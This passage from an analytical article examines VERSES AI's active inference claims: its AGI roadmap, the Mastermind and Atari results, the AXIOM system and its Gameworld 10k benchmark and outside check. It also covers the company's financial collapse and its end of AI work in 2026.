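"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory input, not conscious. The paper rated the theory behind all four stages as established. It equated S2 with what people usually call artificial general intelligence, and S4 roughly with superintelligence.

The criteria describe how an agent calculates, not how much it can do, so a small program in a toy world can satisfy S2. The paper counts S2 as already proved in principle, citing work from 2017. That makes the comparison with general intelligence hard to take seriously. The table also doesn't specify what should have happened by the end of each period. For the first two stages, it probably means deployment at scale, since the only other work left in their rows was special hardware.

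On that reading, the deadlines for S1, S2 and S3 had all passed by January 2026, even counting from the later version of the paper. AXIOM fits the description of S1 because it chose some actions for what it would learn from them, but it did so in simple arcade games. VERSES put Genius on general sale in 2025, which was at least an attempt at deployment. S3 remained a research topic. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) proposed a framework for cooperation between agents that model each other, but Wu and colleagues note that the most similar planner of this kind to their own needs exponentially more computation as agents are added.

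S4 isn't due until the end of 2030, or early 2032 if counted from the paper's later version. By December 2026, the roadmap's supporters had an approved standard and some working simulations, but the company that wrote the roadmap had given up AI research in June. The most capable AI systems were still large neural networks, which are at S0 on the roadmap.

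## What VERSES claimed for its AI and how it ended

On 19 December 2023, VERSES published *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Gabriel René, VERSES's chief executive, argued in the letter that his company qualified, invited OpenAI to evaluate its work and asked for help with its research.

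René based his case on "a significant internal breakthrough". He wrote that it allowed active inference agents to work in real time and at scale, "matching and often surpassing" the best deep learning with orders of magnitude less data. The letter contained no test results. In a press release the same day, VERSES (2023) said more cautiously that its agents "may soon be able to" match and surpass leading systems, and that validation tests would follow in the coming months. René also admitted that development was at an early stage, although the promise he invoked was about projects close to AGI. There is no sign that OpenAI took up the invitation.

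### Mastermind

On 17 December 2024, VERSES (2024) announced that Genius had beaten o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model available to developers, at the code-breaking game Mastermind. One player hides a row of four pegs in any of six colours, and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player says how many pegs are the right colour in the right place and how many are the right colour in the wrong place. VERSES allowed ten guesses. Early in 2025 it gave the same test to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reused Genius's earlier results.

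| | Genius | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved out of 100 | 100 | 71 | 45 |
| Average guesses | 5.6 | 6.1 (solved games only) | 8.5 |
| Total computing time | 5 min 18 s | 12.5 hours | 26 hours |
| Total cost | $0.05 (estimate) | $263 | $38.94 |

These margins are less impressive than they look, because Mastermind has only 1,296 possible codes. A short program can list them all and cross out the ones that don't fit the feedback. If the guess red-red-blue-blue scores nothing, the code uses only the other four colours, and 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 codes remain. In 1976 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method that opens with this pattern and never needs more than five guesses. Later researchers showed that the best possible strategy averages 4.34. Genius averaged 5.6, which is more guesses than Knuth's method needs in its worst case.

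It also worked in much the same way. According to VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, the agent calculated probabilities over the remaining valid codes, chose a guess, and repeated the process. VERSES's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* notes that Genius opened every game with red-red-blue-blue.

The test did reveal weaknesses in the language models of the time. R1 once made the same wrong guess five times. But playing guess by guess is a strange way for a language model to solve Mastermind, since a model that can run code could write Knuth's program instead. René presented the result as evidence that Genius suited cybersecurity, fraud detection and financial forecasting. Unlike Mastermind, those fields have rules that change and feedback that is often late or false.

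### Atari

VERSES next made a claim about old video games. The Atari 100k benchmark tests how well a program plays 26 of them after 100,000 steps of practice on each, or about two hours of human play. On 22 January 2025 VERSES (2025) announced preliminary results for its own variant, Atari 10k, which allows a tenth of that practice. It presented results for three games, Pong, Boxing and Freeway. The company mainly compared Genius with IRIS, a system that learns to predict a game using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Genius trained for two hours on one graphics processor. VERSES trained two copies of IRIS with the same number of steps, one for two hours and the other for two days.

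VERSES's *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence* includes sample games in which Genius beat the computer 20–6 at Pong and 83–63 at Boxing, and got a chicken across the road 17 times in Freeway. IRIS, after two days of training, lost 20–6 at Pong and 69–37 at Boxing, and never got the chicken across. Genius was also smaller, with 350,000 parameters to IRIS's 8 million. In one run of Pong, Genius lost the first four games, fell behind 14–3 in the fifth, and then scored 12 points in a row before its training ended.

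That is impressive learning from so little practice, but the scores were single examples rather than averages over repeated runs, and the Pong chart compared each system's highest score. VERSES also claimed that Genius matched or beat leading models trained on ten times as much data, but three games out of 26 are limited evidence for that. In the same post, the company said any "competent and experienced developer" could write a program to solve a particular game or logic puzzle. That is also a fair objection to its own Mastermind test.

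VERSES promised more games, outside validation and a full paper. A paper came out in May, but it was about AXIOM and a new set of games, and it listed Atari among the "more complex domains" left for future work. The company's press release nevertheless announced a victory at the "'Gameworld 10k' Atari Challenge".

### How AXIOM learns a game

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025), which Friston co-authored, described a system that learns a game from raw pixels without a neural network. AXIOM consists of four mixture models, which are statistical models that sort data into groups not defined in advance.

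The slot model finds the objects. It treats each pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and represents the picture as a set of coloured blobs, each with a centre, a width and a height. The identity model then sorts the blobs into types by colour and shape, so whatever AXIOM learns about one red ball applies to every red ball.

The transition model has a set of simple motions that all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule that turns an object's current state into its next one. In a simplified example, a ball at height h moves v per frame. Its next state is (h + v, v) in free flight and (h − v, −v) if it bounces. AXIOM can build the complicated zigzag of a whole rally from a few such rules.

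The recurrent model predicts which rule will apply. It learns which motions and rewards go with which circumstances, such as the object's position and type, the distance to the nearest other object, and the player's latest action. After some practice it can predict that a ball near the bat will bounce, and that the player will lose a point if the ball reaches the bottom of the screen.

AXIOM adds groups to these models as it plays. For each new observation y, it scores how well every existing group predicts it, using the logarithm of the probability density, and compares the best score with a threshold:

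τ = ln p₀(y) + ln α

Here p₀(y) is the density of the observation under an empty group, and α controls how readily the model adds groups. If p₀(y) is 0.001 and α is 0.1, the threshold is ln 0.0001, or −9.2. If the observation's density under the best group is 0.01, the score is −4.6 and AXIOM adds the observation to that group. If the density is only 0.00001, the score is −11.5 and AXIOM starts a new group.

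This alone would produce a long list of unrelated incidents, so every 500 frames AXIOM tries to merge groups in the recurrent model and keeps a merger if it lowers expected free energy. For example, it can combine a ball missed on the left and another missed on the right into a single rule about the bottom of the screen. Merging mattered a great deal in some games, such as Gold, where the average score fell from 190 to 45 without it.

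To choose an action, AXIOM simulates possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. In AXIOM, the preferred outcomes are rewards, and the information gain is about the recurrent model.

### The results on Gameworld 10k

The same team built the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, and generated its ten games with help from a large language model. The games use plain, single-coloured shapes. Each system played each game in ten separate runs of 10,000 steps. The team compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind system that learns a neural model of a game and practises inside it, and BBF, which learns the value of actions without such a model. The table gives average total rewards and includes a version of AXIOM that ignored information gain.

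| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | DreamerV3 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −114 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 | −1 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 | −48 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −45 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 35 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 60 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 | 122 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −55 | −96 |

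AXIOM did better than both rival systems in six games, matched the better one in Aviate and Jump, and did worse than both in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues describe it as at least on par in every game, which overstates its result in Cross. Its lead was largest in Gold and Hunt, where the other two had barely started to learn. Both improved at those games with longer training.

The second column matters most for active inference. Removing information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. In Bounce, removing it lowered the score. Heins and colleagues explain that seeking information can lead the agent into situations where it loses points. Information gain might do better in a longer test, because these totals include every point lost while learning.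 Even so, most of AXIOM's advantage here seems to come from its model of objects, which an ordinary reward-maximising planner could also use. That fits Millidge's doubt that active inference has any "secret sauce".

### The headline figures and the outside check

On 2 June 2025 VERSES (2025) announced that AXIOM played 60% better than DreamerV3 and was 39 times faster and cheaper. The 60% came from scores of 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3, on a scale where 0 was random play, 0.5 was competent and 1 was optimal. AXIOM reached competence after an average of 3,175 steps and about ten minutes of processor time, compared with 24,207 steps and more than six hours for DreamerV3. The release did not mention BBF. According to VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM 'Digital Brain'*, BBF scored 0.49 but needed only about 35 minutes, so AXIOM was 3.6 times faster than BBF.

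VERSES submitted its code to a consultancy, Soothsayer Analytics, which ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on the same games, again ten times each. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, obtained scores close to the published ones, although DreamerV3 now also scored higher in Impact. They found AXIOM faster in every game, with an average of about 0.47 seconds per step across the ten, compared with about 1.03 for DreamerV3. At those speeds, AXIOM would take 25 minutes to complete its step count in the press release and DreamerV3 would take 6.9 hours, which makes AXIOM about 16 times faster rather than 39. Deshpande and colleagues caution that some of AXIOM's measured time may have been overhead.

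AXIOM's advantage over DreamerV3 in learning speed depends heavily on the pass mark. With a single, fairly low mark for all games, based on VERSES's definition of competence, both systems needed about 2,060 steps on average, excluding two runs in which DreamerV3 never reached the mark. With separate marks for each game, AXIOM's lead was much clearer. DreamerV3 reached the mark in only three of ten runs in Gold and four of ten in Fruits and Hunt.

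The check was also less independent than the words "Independent Validation Report" in its title suggest. Deshpande and colleagues list Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, while the company's press release gives his affiliation as Soothsayer. One of the two may be a mistake. Running the company's code on its own games can confirm its figures, but it can't show whether the system works anywhere else.

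### Built-in knowledge

AXIOM starts with many assumptions that happen to be true in Gameworld. It assumes that the world consists of objects that keep moving in the same way until something interferes, affect each other only at close range, and keep their colour and shape. When the researchers changed the colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Its score dipped and then recovered. The researchers could prevent the dip by making AXIOM identify objects by shape alone.

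Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, defended this approach in a public conversation with Friston at the 2025 International Workshop on Active Inference. In its newsletter, VERSES quoted him as saying that many people in machine learning have a "violent aversion" to innate structure, and that the company deserved credit for not sharing it. He has a point, since human infants also seem to expect objects to move smoothly, and nobody considers that an unfair advantage. AXIOM's results also support him. When the researchers fixed the distance at which objects interact, tuning it for each game, the average score rose in nine of the ten games.

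But built-in knowledge helps only where it is true. A person in a striped shirt isn't one blob of colour, and a bond market has no visible objects. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand, and they hoped later versions would discover such assumptions from data. Until then, someone would have to work out the right assumptions for each new field, which is the old difficulty of active inference that AXIOM was supposed to ease. VERSES called AXIOM a "digital brain" and assigned each of its four models to a region of the cortex, but this doesn't solve the problem, and none of the experiments tested AXIOM's resemblance to a brain.

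ARC-AGI-3 was available as a harder test. It is a set of small interactive games whose rules a player has to discover without instructions. VERSES said AXIOM had already demonstrated the skills needed in such environments, and in an interview for VERSES, Friston described his talks with the challenge's creator, François Chollet, as "a meeting of minds". But from the autumn of 2025 until the closure, VERSES listed no headline announcing a score on the test.

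### Running out of money

For a while, investors paid for the research. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, invested $10 million in 2024. On the day of the AXIOM announcement, VERSES had a market value of about C$146 million, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI gives Google's DreamerV3 a rude awakening* (2025).

By that autumn the company was short of cash. It announced a financing deal with a "notional value" of C$14 million, but the first instalment was C$700,000. It cut staff at the same time and reorganised the remaining teams around financial services, smart cities and robotics, where it said it already had customers. Over the winter it raised another C$2.65 million through convertible debentures, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

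In February 2026 both founders, Dan Mapes and René, resigned from their posts and from the board, for what VERSES called personal reasons. The chief accounting officer left too. David Scott, a former marketing executive at Amazon Web Services, became interim chief executive. He said he was confident in the technology and would focus on turning research into products and earning revenue soon, starting with finance.

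Four months later, in VERSES AI's closure announcement of 18 June, he said the company had already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he arrived. Since then it had tried to raise money, merge with another company and sell assets, but had failed to close a deal. The board said it was ending AI work because of limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of product development, and the time it would take to reach the market and earn revenue.

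The president, James Hendrickson, and the chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, resigned over disagreements with the board, including one about unpaid wages. VERSES announced Friston's resignation at the same time but didn't connect it with those disagreements. The company also ended a licensing agreement with Prodigii AI and its relationship with an unnamed "major global investment firm". It warned that it might not find any transaction that would let it continue operating.

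Most of this concerns the business, and two of the board's four reasons were about capital. A company can run out of money even if its method works, and a bad market for small technology shares would have hurt VERSES however capable its agents were.

The other two reasons do have some bearing on the technology. If the 2023 breakthrough had let agents match deep learning at scale, two and a half years should have been enough to produce a convincing product or a strong result on someone else's benchmark. VERSES published results on a puzzle that Knuth had solved decades earlier, sample scores from three Atari games, and a careful paper about ten simple games of its own. None of these tests used Genius on a customer's problem, such as forecasting a portfolio. The failed attempts to sell or merge suggest that potential buyers were not convinced either, though debts and unpaid staff can put off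 a buyer who likes the technology.

This counts more against what VERSES said about its method than against the method itself. AXIOM did learn some games with remarkably little practice, and the company's finances around its closure don't change that result. VERSES had released the Gameworld code under the permissive MIT licence and AXIOM's code under a licence for academic research. Researchers can therefore try AXIOM on games that break its assumptions, such as those with patterned characters or objects that act on each other from across the screen.
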